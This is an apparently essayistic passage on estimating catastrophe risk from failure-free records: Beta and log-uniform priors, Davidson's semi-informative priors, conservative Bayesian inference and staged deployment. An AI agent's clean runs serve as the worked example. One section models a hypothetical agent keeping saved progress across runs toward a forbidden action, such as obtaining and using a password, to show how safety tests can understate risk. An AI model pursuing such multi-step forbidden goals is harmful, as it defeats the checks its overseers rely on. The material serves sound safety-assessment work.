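The middle column helps check whether a prior matches what the forecaster believed. A company that expected its agent to get through 10,000 runs safely did not hold the uniform prior, under which that outcome had a probability of 1 in 10,001. But a high figure doesn't prove that a prior is good, since a forecaster who was certain from the start that the agent could never fail would get 100%.

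In most statistical work, the choice of prior soon stops mattering, but it keeps mattering when the record contains no failures. If 100 of the agent's 10,000 runs had failed, a Beta(a, b) prior would give a forecast of (a + 100)/(a + b + 10,000). The chance of failure on the next run would be 1.01% under the uniform prior and 1.00% under Beta(0.01, 1). With no failures, the numerator is just a, which is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.01 for Beta(0.01, 1). Extending the record to a million clean runs would lower both forecasts by a factor of about 100, but the uniform forecast would stay about 100 times the other however long the record grew.

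A record of n runs without a failure is strong evidence against failure rates well above 1/n but almost no evidence against rates well below it. An agent with a failure rate of one in a million would complete 10,000 runs without a failure 99% of the time, and an agent with a rate of one in a billion would do so 99.999% of the time. A forecaster who sees 10,000 clean runs therefore has almost no reason to change their prior view of how likely one of those rates is relative to the other.

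### Semi-informative priors

A forecaster who cannot get a prior from the record has to find it elsewhere. Davidson tried to do this in detail for the arrival of AGI, an event that has never happened. His *semi-informative priors* are Beta priors that he chose by comparing AGI with other technologies. In his forecast, the arrival of AGI corresponds to the catastrophe and a year without AGI to a clean trial.

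He describes each prior by two numbers that are easier to judge than a and b. The *first-trial probability*, 1/N, is the chance that the event happens on the first trial, and equals a/(a + b). The number of *virtual successes*, v, is the same as a. After n trials without the event, the chance on the next one is

1/(N + n/v).

A clean record barely changes a low first-trial probability. Davidson imagines a traveller in an unfamiliar country who has seen ten dry days. With one virtual success, an initial estimate of a 1/2 chance of rain each day falls to 1/12, but an initial estimate of 1/50 falls only to 1/60. A reviewer who gave the agent a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe on its first run would, also with one virtual success, put the chance at 1 in 1,010,000 after 10,000 clean runs. That forecast would be low because of the reviewer's initial estimate, so the company could not fairly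 credit its clean record.

The number of virtual successes determines how fast the estimate falls. Davidson compared several values for someone who began with a 1/100 chance of AGI each year:

| Virtual successes | After 50 years without AGI | After 100 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

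He found the fall with 0.1 virtual successes much too steep, because 50 years without the event are unsurprising if its annual chance is 1/100. He found the fall with 10 too shallow, because 100 years without the event would be somewhat surprising at that annual chance, with a probability of about 37%. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. He thought a value as low as 0.1 might be reasonable for someone who knew that AGI would be either very easy or very hard to build. That exception may suit some AI failures better than AGI. If a flaw would cause trouble often when present and never when absent, a reviewer has good reason to expect a failure rate that is either high or close to zero.

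Using one virtual success is practical because a first-trial probability of 1/N then implies a 50% chance that the event happens within the first N − 1 trials. A reviewer can estimate how many runs it would take for a catastrophe to become as likely as not, and set the prior from that number.

For the first-trial probability, Davidson used four *reference classes*, groups of past or present cases that resemble the development of AGI in some respect:

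| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

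The conjectures had the best data, but he judged them the least relevant. He considered the first class the most informative, although he had to allow for selection bias in his list of 11 successes. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all four arguments fairly weak. With calendar years as trials and one virtual success, the low end of that range gave a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and the high end gave 8.9%. A company could build a prior for its agent in the same way, using incident records from earlier agents or from people who do similar work with the same access. It would also have to weigh the quality of each set of records against how closely the cases resemble its own agent.

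Davidson also tried adding a point mass that gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 raised that chance to 23%, and including the point mass lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance that AGI was impossible rose to 67%, and the forecast for 2036 fell from 18% to 5.9%. The point mass gains most when the rest of the prior gave the event a high probability of having happened already, which is also why the agent's two mixed priors differed.

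### The objection to a constant chance

These priors all assume that the event is equally likely on each trial. In the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the framework, one reader denied that this was "anything like a remotely sane model" of AGI development. The assumption implies that a failed attempt brings researchers no closer to success. The reader thought the earliest attempts at any specific invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place.

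Another commenter replied that invention often does proceed by trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for the light bulb, and carbonised cotton would have worked just as well if he had tried it first. The critic answered that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing a bulb. Edison's search was a short period at the end of a long history, and the chance of success could be roughly constant only over a period like that.

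Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He suggests starting the count later, once success has become possible, though he admits the chance would really rise gradually. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several separate tasks to reach AGI, giving them the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years as the simple model. Their annual chances were much lower at first, but after a few decades were within a factor of two of the simple model's. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, requiring two tasks raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 tasks raised it to 6.9%.

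His more general reply is that the forecast depends on the probabilities assigned to different waiting times, which one can judge directly without believing that the chance is constant across trials. He argues that another reasonable family of distributions would give similar results, but concedes that the argument is inconclusive and that he examined only a few alternatives. The models agree partly because none of them uses information about how many tasks remain. A forecaster who knew that several were left might have reason to expect a lower chance than the simple model gives.

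The reply therefore defends the priors as a rough summary of ignorance about timing, but does not refute the critic's point about long histories. The agent's 10,000 logged runs took place over 100 days on a single release, so they are more like Edison's search than the whole history of electric lighting. The year ahead is harder to treat as a continuation of those runs because it includes four new releases.

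## From the next trial to a whole deployment

The chance of a catastrophe on run 10,001 differs by a factor of up to 10,000 across the six priors, but it is at most 0.01% under all of them. A reviewer who looked only at that figure might approve the deployment under any of the priors. Over the company's planned million runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe ranges from 0.01% to 99% across the same six priors. The record, the horizon and the assumption of exchangeable runs are the same in each case, so the whole range comes from the prior.

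### The forecast for m trials

Let A(n) be the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over the prior, which is the probability, judged before any trials, that the first n will all be clean. In this notation, the general forecast that followed from de Finetti's theorem is

P(next m clean | n clean) = A(n + m) / A(n).

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this ratio of two averages to work out how much further a fleet of self-driving vehicles can operate after a period without accidents.

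For a Beta(a, b) prior, the ratio has a simple approximation. After n clean trials, the next is clean with probability (b + n)/(a + b + n). Multiplying m such factors, with the record one trial longer each time, gives the chance that all m are clean. When n is much larger than a and b, the factor after i further clean trials is close to 1 − a/(n + i). The logarithm of the product is then about −a times the sum of 1/(n + i), and that sum is about ln((n + m)/n). Therefore

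P(next m clean | n clean) ≈ (n/(n + m))ᵃ.

The result depends on a and the ratio of the horizon to the record, but not on b. For the agent, n/(n + m) is 1/101. Under the uniform prior, a = 1, so the chance of a million clean runs is about 1%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance is the square root of 1/101, or about 10%. Under Beta(0.01, 1), it is the hundredth root, or about 95.5%.

The log-uniform prior needs a separate calculation. If it runs from L to U, and n lies well between 1/U and 1/L, then

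A(n) ≈ [ln(1/(nL)) − 0.577] / ln(U/L).

With L = 10⁻⁹ and U = 0.1, each tenfold increase in the number of runs lowers A by 12.5 percentage points, because the prior assigns an eighth of its probability to each factor of ten in the failure rate. Going from 10,000 runs to 1,010,000 is slightly more than two tenfold increases, so A falls from 59.4% to 34.3%. If a prior puts half its probability on a failure rate of zero, A(n) is one half plus half of what A(n) would be under the other component alone.

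The table gives both averages for each prior. Dividing the third column by the second gives the chance of a deployment without a catastrophic failure, and the last column gives the chance of at least one.

| Prior | Chance in advance of 10,000 clean runs | Chance in advance of 1,010,000 clean runs | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99% |
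| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.564% | 0.056% | 90% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 | 59.4% | 34.3% | 42% |
| Half at zero, half log-uniform | 79.7% | 67.2% | 16% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 90.7% | 86.6% | 4.5% |
| Half at zero, half uniform | 50.005% | 50.00005% | 0.01% |

### The failure rates that decide the forecast

If the failure rate were known to be θ, the chance of at least one catastrophe in m runs would be about 1 − e^(−mθ). For a million runs, that is 9.5% at a rate of 1 in 10 million, 63% at 1 in a million and 99.995% at 1 in 100,000. A catastrophe is therefore unlikely if the rate is well below 1/m and almost certain if it is well above.

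The clean record is strong evidence only against rates well above 1/n, which is 1 in 10,000 for the agent. An agent with a rate between 1/m and 1/n, here 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, had a reasonable chance of completing 10,000 clean runs but will probably cause a catastrophe in the next million. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how much prior probability lies in this range compared with below it, including any at exactly zero.

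| Prior | Prior probability in the band | Prior probability below the band | Probability after the record that the rate exceeds 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.57% | 0.06% | 89% |
| Log-uniform | 25% | 37.5% | 37% |
| Half at zero, half log-uniform | 12.5% | 69% | 14% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 4.1% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Half at zero, half uniform | 0.005% | 50% | 0.01% |

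The last column nearly matches the forecasts for the million runs. A reviewer can therefore approximate the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment by the probability that the failure rate is above 1/N, where N is the number of planned runs.

The uniform prior gives the band only a 0.01% probability, but it gives the rates below the band a hundred times less. Once the record has nearly eliminated the high rates, the band therefore has most of the remaining probability. Putting half the prior at a failure rate of zero makes the band about 10,000 times less probable than zero and lowers the forecast from 99% to 0.01%. Someone who says that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is unlikely should therefore also say how likely a much lower rate is.

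A longer horizon lowers the bottom of the band, because failure rates too low to matter over a million runs can matter over more. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 42% over a million further runs to 83% over 100 million, and it approaches 100% as the horizon grows. If half the prior probability is instead on a rate of exactly zero, the chance rises from 16% to 31% and can never exceed 37%, because the clean record raises the probability of a zero rate to 63%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the same kind of limit for safety-critical software. As the number of future uses grows, its most pessimistic probability of failure-free operation does not fall below the lowest posterior probability that the software has no faults.

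### Compounding an uncertain rate

A reviewer who needs a forecast for more than the next run can overestimate the risk by compounding the next-run figure. After 10,000 runs without a catastrophe, the uniform prior gives a 1 in 10,002 chance of one on the next run. If every later run independently had that same chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 10,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,002)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, but the uniform prior gives 50%.

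The calculation is wrong because 1 in 10,002 is an average over many possible failure rates, but all the runs share one true rate. The same mistake gave Davidson's red button a 58% chance of making a sound in three presses, although there was only a 50% chance that it could make a sound at all.

Both methods predict the same average number of catastrophes, m times the average rate, which is about one for the agent's next 10,000 runs. When the rate is uncertain, the catastrophes are concentrated in the possible futures where the rate is high, so more futures have none than if the rate were known, and those that have any tend to have several. Mathematically, the average of (1 − θ)ᵐ is never less than (1 − the average of θ)ᵐ, so compounding never understates the chance of at least one catastrophe when the trials are exchangeable with an unknown rate.

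The size of the error depends on the horizon. Over 1,000 runs, a tenth of the record, compounding gives 9.5% and the uniform prior gives 9.1%, a difference that would change few decisions. Over a million runs, the error can be very large. The log-uniform prior gives a 42% chance of catastrophe, but compounding its forecast for the next run gives 99.99%. For Beta(0.01, 1), the correct figure is 4.5% and compounding gives 63%. A company that compounds might reject a deployment even though its own prior implies a much lower risk.

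Forecasts of nuclear war can make the same mistake. Suppose an expert puts the chance of nuclear war in the next year at 1%. Compounding this over 100 years gives 63%, but that treats the 1% as fixed, like the known bias of a coin, so the forecast for the hundredth year would still be 1% after 99 years without nuclear war. Most experts would lower their estimate long before then. Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, the annual chance also starts at 1% but falls to 1 in 150 after 50 years without nuclear war, and the chance of nuclear war within the century is 50%.

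Other priors with the same first-year forecast give different results for the century. Beta(0.1, 9.9) gives 22%, because it puts most of its probability on very low rates. Beta(10, 990) represents a much firmer opinion about the rate and gives 62%, almost the same as compounding. Extending a one-year forecast to a century therefore requires knowing how readily the expert would revise it.

Just as compounding a yearly forecast overstates the long-run risk, spreading a long-run forecast evenly over the years understates the risk at the start. If an expert gives a 1 in 6 chance of nuclear war over the next century, the constant yearly risk that would produce it is 0.18%. But if the expert would lower their estimate of the yearly risk after peaceful years, the first year's risk must be above 0.18% to offset the lower risk in later years. A Beta prior with a = 1 that matches the forecast for the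 century gives 0.20% for the first year, and one with a = 0.1 gives 0.5%.

Neither calculation works if the expert expects most of the danger to come from a single change, such as the introduction of a new weapon. The risk is then concentrated around that change and shouldn't be spread evenly over the years. The agent's planned year may present the same problem, because any of the four new releases could introduce a flaw.

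### Runs that build on earlier runs

The forecast for m runs also assumes that a clean run leaves the next one no closer to catastrophe. This assumption can fail if the catastrophe takes several steps and the agent keeps its progress between runs, for example in saved files. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models such a catastrophe as a chain of k steps. The agent has B attempts in total, and each attempt at a step has a small probability p of success. If any failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the chain is about Bpᵏ. If it keeps every completed step, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, as long as Bp is small.

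Suppose the agent must obtain a forbidden password and then use it, and each step succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, its chance of completing both steps is about 0.001% if a failure erases its progress and about 0.5% if the password stays on disk. In 10,000 attempts, the chances are about 0.01% and 26%. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts only when progress is lost.

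Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to safety tests that start an agent at each step of a dangerous task and record whether it gets any further. In their example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of the agent completing the whole task in deployment stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was when the testers placed it there, which the tests do not check.

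A company can sometimes restore the simpler case by deleting the agent's files and credentials after each run. If it can't, it is better to count each chain of runs that share files as one trial, so the clean record contains fewer trials.

### How far a clean record reaches

The results suggest that when trials are exchangeable and could have revealed the catastrophe, a clean record alone generally supports a confident forecast only for far fewer future trials than the record contains. To forecast further ahead, one needs other evidence for the prior.

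Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure over a short horizon is roughly the number of trials ahead divided by the number already completed without failure. For a program that has handled 4,602 requests without failing, Salako and Muhammad put the chance of at least one failure at 1% over the next 46 requests, 9.8% over the next 500 and 17.8% over the next 1,000. The company would need 99 million runs without a catastrophe to bring the chance of one over the agent's million runs down to 1%.

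The rule can also be justified without a prior. Suppose the company decides in advance to allow m further runs if the first 10,000 are clean. For a given failure rate, the chance that the agent passes this test and then causes a catastrophe is

(1 − θ)ⁿ [1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ].

Suppose a company deploys an agent for m runs only if it first completes 10,000 trials without a failure. Before the first trial, we can bound the chance that the agent will pass and then fail in deployment. If m is 100, this chance is below 0.4% whatever the failure rate, because an agent likely to fail in 100 runs would almost certainly have failed in the first 10,000. If m is 10,000, the chance can reach 25%. If m is 1,000,000, it can reach 95%, at a failure rate of about 1 in 217,000. Once an agent has passed, forecasting whether it will fail still requires a prior over its failure rate.

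Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that meets a required level of confidence the *confidence horizon*. If the company wants at least a 95% chance of no catastrophe, its 10,000 clean runs give these horizons:

| Prior | Further runs allowed |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 526 |
| Jeffreys | 1,080 |
| Log-uniform | 7,300 |
| Half at zero, half log-uniform | 33,000 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1.7 million |
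| Half at zero, half uniform | No limit |

The planned million runs fit only within the last two horizons, and both depend on a strong prior belief that the agent's failure rate is negligible. Bishop and colleagues calculate how strong that belief must be when the forecaster states only the probability that the system can never fail and assumes the worst about everything else. For 95% confidence that no failure will occur over a horizon one twenty-fifth as long as the record, a prior probability of 7% is enough. The required probability rises to 82% for a horizon as long as the record and almost 95% for one a hundred times as long. In that last case, the forecaster must start with nearly all the confidence that the record was supposed to provide.

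A horizon measured in runs can be short in calendar time. Under the log-uniform prior, the horizon is 7,300 runs, which would take the company 73 days at its past rate of 100 a day but less than three days at the rate it plans for the coming year. Bishop and colleagues calculate this effect for a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month. If that fleet is allowed five times as much further operation as it has already had, it will use up the allowance in only 1.45 times the time it has been operating.

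They recommend expanding in stages, with each clean stage justifying a larger one. This keeps the risk of each stage within a chosen limit, but the risks still add up. Suppose the company uses the uniform prior and approves a stage whenever its chance of being clean is at least 95%. It then needs 90 stages, growing from 526 runs to about 50,000, to complete a million runs. The chance that all 90 are clean is 0.95^90, or about 1%, the same as if the company had approved the whole deployment at once. Bishop and colleagues limit the total risk by starting with a substantial probability that the system can never fail. If that probability is 92%, the total risk over all stages is at most 8%. Without such a starting point, stages help only if the company gathers other evidence between them and is willing to stop.

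Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered a program that has run for some time without failing. With a prior that expresses no knowledge of the failure rate, they arrived at the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule, which gives the program an even chance of lasting as long again. To get an even chance of surviving a billion hours, testers would need a billion hours without a failure. A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but the prior then has to supply the missing confidence. Testers who can run the program for only a thousand hours, but want to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million, must believe almost exactly that before they start.

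Readers later cited this work for a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had proposed no such number, because the limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available. By then, cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. But the longer the test, the more the conclusion depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can detect a failure.

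A reviewer can see how much a record contributes by forecasting the million runs with and without it. Under Beta(0.01, 1), the chance of a catastrophe falls from 13% before any runs to 4.5% after 10,000 clean ones, so most of the reassurance comes from the prior. Under the log-uniform prior, it falls from 66% to 42%. Under a prior with half its probability at zero and half spread uniformly, it falls from 50% to 0.01%, but only because that prior puts almost no probability on rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

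## Bounding the forecast when no full prior can be defended

Two of the six priors gave the agent a 50% chance of never being able to cause the catastrophe and differed only in how they spread the other 50%, yet their forecasts for run 10,001 differed by a factor of about 340. A reviewer may be able to defend the 50% but not any particular way of spreading the rest. In that case, the reviewer can calculate the highest forecast that any spread would give, which is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is about eight times the higher of the two forecasts and 2,800 times the lower.

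In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the reviewer states only the beliefs about the failure rate that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, updates each one on the record and reports the least favourable result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) for experts who make a claim about a program's reliability but cannot be certain it is true.

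In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) give a reason to use this method for catastrophes in particular. Engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes its old record obsolete. In practice, assessors therefore only ever work with clean records, and ordinary estimates from those are too optimistic.

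### The worst prior has two points

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is r, and the developers aimed for a stricter goal, ε. The reviewer has confidence c, before any trials, that the rate is at most ε, and has no other beliefs about it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how confident this reviewer can be that the rate is at most r. According to their Theorem 1, after n clean trials the lowest confidence that any consistent prior allows is

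c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ].

This is Bayes's rule for someone who thinks only two failure rates are possible, ε with probability c and r with probability 1 − c. The proof starts from an arbitrary prior and makes it worse in three steps:

1. Divide the possible rates into those up to ε, those between ε and r, and those above r. Within each group, the clean record affects the result only through the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ. A single well-chosen rate has the same average, so three points can replace the whole prior.
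2. Rates between ε and r meet the requirement. Moving their probability above r lowers the reviewer's confidence, and the stated belief allows it, so the worst prior leaves the middle group empty.
3. Slide the two remaining points to where they do most damage. The good point goes up to ε, where a clean record is least likely and therefore earns the least credit. The bad point goes down to r (strictly, just above it), where a clean record does least to rule it out.

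This two-point prior is the least favourable one consistent with the reviewer's beliefs, and the reviewer does not have to believe in it. The theorem assumes independent trials with a constant failure rate, though later versions of the method relax both assumptions.

For example, take a reviewer who is 90% confident that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in a million, at a company that requires at most 1 in 100,000. An agent at the first rate has a 90.5% chance of completing 100,000 clean runs, and an agent at the second has a 36.8% chance. After 100,000 clean runs, the guaranteed confidence is

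(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%.

Reaching 99% confidence means raising the odds from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. Since n clean runs multiply the odds by about e^(n(r − ε)), this takes ln(11)/(9 × 10⁻⁶), or about 266,000 runs. The company's 10,000 runs would raise the reviewer's confidence only from 90% to 90.8%.

The initial confidence has a large effect on the result:

| Confidence before any runs | Guaranteed after 100,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% | Clean runs needed for 99% |
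|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 571,000 | 755,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 327,000 | 511,000 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 83,000 | 266,000 |
| 99% | 99.6% | None | None |

A clean record, however long, cannot guarantee any confidence that the rate is below the goal. The stated belief allows the rate to be exactly 1 in a million, and the record cannot rule that out without some further belief about lower rates. A requirement only slightly looser than the goal also takes many clean runs to meet. If the company required a rate of at most 1.1 in a million, the reviewer with 90% confidence would need about 7.5 million clean runs to reach 95%, compared with 2.7 million under the rule of three.

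### Driving tests and ultra-high reliability

The best-known calculation from a clean record is a 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation of how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the rule of three gives about 275 million miles for 95% confidence. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour.

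Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for a manufacturer that aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The required distance falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, and rises to 476 million with 10% confidence. A conservative method can therefore require less testing than the classical one, because it counts evidence from design and verification that the classical calculation leaves out. The comparison is not exact, because RAND's 95%, like any figure from the rule of three, is not the probability that the cars are safe enough.

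Civil aviation had already faced a harder version of this problem. Its rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Even with 90% prior confidence in a rate 100 times lower, the theorem would require about 750 million hours.

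Engineers call requirements like this *ultra-high*. A system can fall short of them and still pass any test its makers could feasibly run. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that testing alone could not show that software met such a requirement, as did Littlewood and Strigini. Aviation regulators instead rely on checks of the development process. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical tests, according to Bishop and colleagues. These tests are feasible because the software is usually one of several layers of protection, so no single layer has to meet an ultra-high requirement.

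To limit the chance of a catastrophe in the agent's million planned runs to 1%, the company needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million runs. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take 300 million runs without a catastrophe, 300 times the planned deployment.

### A prior can be cautious for one question and optimistic for another

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior depends on the question, so using the same one for every question is a mistake. They compared confidence that the failure rate is below a limit with the expected failure rate, which is also the chance that the next trial fails. Using the worst prior for one to calculate the other gave results that were too optimistic.

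Reusing the worst prior for one question to answer another can cause a large error when the deployment is long. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million, and asks whether it is at most 1 in 10 million. The worst prior for this question puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10 million, because 10,000 clean runs are almost no evidence against a rate that low. If the reviewer then uses the same prior to forecast the next million runs, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.8%. Other priors consistent with the same belief put it as high as 10.4%.

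The first question treats all rates above the limit as equally bad, so the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% at the rate that is hardest to detect. A forecast also depends on how far above the limit the rate is. For a forecast of the next million runs, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% at a rate of about one catastrophe in 210,000 runs. An agent with that rate would have a 95% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a catastrophe and a 99% chance of causing at least one in the next million.

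In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied safety monitors whose logs count failures but do not separate false alarms from missed hazards. They found that an analyst can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when trying to use them conservatively.

### The worst forecast for a million runs

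The 10.4% comes from a formula that Salako and Muhammad published in 2025 for the lowest probability of m future trials without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo had solved a special case in 2013, in which the reviewer states only the probability that the software has no faults. In the general version, the reviewer divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each. After a clean record, the worst prior again puts each interval's probability at a single point. The position of these points depends on a critical rate y, which satisfies

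(1 − y)ᵐ = φ n/(n + m),

where φ is the worst-case probability that all m trials are clean. Intervals below y have their probability at the upper end, intervals above y have it at the lower end, and the interval that contains y has it at y itself. The critical rate is the most damaging compromise between surviving the record and failing afterwards. For the agent, it is the rate of about 1 in 210,000.

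In this example, the 10,000 clean runs make little difference. Before any runs, 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million means the chance of catastrophe in the next million runs could be as high as 10.9%. The clean runs lower this bound to 10.4%, and a million clean runs would lower it to 3.6%. No number of clean runs could lower it below about 1%, because a system that meets the goal of 1 in 100 million could still carry that much risk over a million runs.

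A second belief can lower the worst-case chance of catastrophe more than a longer record can. If the reviewer is also 99% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, that chance falls from 10.4% to 2.7%. But being 99% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 would hardly change it, because the critical rate is below that limit. Extra evidence is therefore most useful when it rules out rates near the critical one.

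Salako and Muhammad also calculated how many more clean requests are needed when a reviewer states only part of a prior. Under the uniform prior, their program needed 4,602 clean requests to reach a 99% chance that the next 46 would be clean. When they kept only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), guaranteeing the same 99% took 46,861 clean requests, about ten times as many. The uniform prior spreads 99.99% of its probability over all rates above 1 in 10,000, and a short clean record rules out most of those rates. The partial prior allows all of that probability to sit at about 1 in 4,200, a rate that takes many more clean requests to rule out. As the reviewer adds more and narrower ranges, the worst case approaches the result for the full prior.

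### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues recommend expanding in stages, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*. Each stage without a failure improves the worst case, so the next stage can be larger.

Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident that the agent cannot cause the catastrophe at all, and approves each stage only if its worst-case chance of a catastrophe is at most 5%. After 10,000 clean runs, the first stage can be about 31,000 runs. As long as each stage is clean, the second can be 129,000 runs and the third 533,000, which leaves 307,000 for the fourth and last. With the uniform prior, the same limit required 90 stages.

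As before, releasing the agent in stages doesn't change the total risk, which here is a worst-case 9.5% chance of catastrophe over the full million runs, but it limits exposure while the company waits for evidence. If a catastrophe takes weeks to come to light, a fully released agent could cause several more before anyone knows about the first. A pause between stages gives the harm time to appear while the agent has completed only 31,000 new runs.

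The first stage depends most heavily on the initial confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, calculate the risk for a newly certified aircraft. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most 10⁻⁹, and certain that it is no more than 1 in 1,000. The chance on the first flight could then be as high as

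0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of this comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming 10⁻¹² with the same confidence would leave the result practically unchanged, while halving the doubt would halve the risk.

Accident-free missions reduce the worst-case risk only gradually. If assessors start out 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100,000 missions, they need about 1,000 accident-free missions before the worst-case chance of an accident on the next one falls to 1 in 10,000.

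### Where the initial confidence comes from

The main objection to the method is that reviewers must still defend an initial confidence, even though they no longer have to defend the shape of the prior. After 100,000 clean runs, a reviewer who began at 90% can claim 95.7% confidence, while one who began at 10% can claim only 21%. The initial confidence cannot come from those runs, because that would count the same evidence twice.

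Defenders reply that a reviewer can justify one or two probabilities more easily than a complete curve. Zhao and colleagues add that a company must already have substantial confidence in a vehicle before testing it on public roads. They would estimate that confidence from the service history of similar systems that passed the same checks, as Rushby and colleagues would, and lower the estimate to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulations could raise the estimate, as could checks on a simpler safety system that stops the car without machine learning. For robots, they suggest compliance with an industrial safety standard as supporting evidence.

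Bishop and colleagues propose that companies and regulators also study how often past safety claims proved wrong, and how badly. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose safety assessments were badly mistaken. Such a study could supply both the chance that a claim is false and a plausible failure rate if it is.

Historical evidence is much easier to find for modest claims than for extreme ones. To check that one earlier agent had a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 million, the company would need about 300 million runs of it without a failure. To show that a fraction such as 90% of earlier agents met that bound, it would need records from many agents. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even an extensive history cannot distinguish systems with no design faults from systems whose faults very rarely cause failures. They also say that researchers still need to find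 out how to support the strong beliefs that the safety targets for self-driving cars require.

The company has a better case for trusting the separate program that rejects large transfers, since engineers may have records of similar programs. But those records would support confidence only that the agent won't make a disastrous payment, not that it won't delete a customer's database.

If the initial belief is too confident, the result is no longer conservative. In a simulation of an underwater robot, Zhao and colleagues began with 90% confidence that a certain unsafe state could never lead to catastrophe, although they had set the true chance at 1 in 100,000 each time the robot left that state. After 49 simulated missions, their estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, still above the true value. But the estimate keeps falling with each exit that doesn't lead to catastrophe, and after about 4,000 such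 exits it would drop below the true value. A robot with the true failure rate would reach that point without a catastrophe 96% of the time.

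## What a clean record cannot distinguish

A clean run is evidence, however weak, against a high failure rate only if the catastrophe could have happened in that run. Every forecast and bound so far assumes that it could. If it could not, the run is no evidence about how dangerous the system is in other settings.

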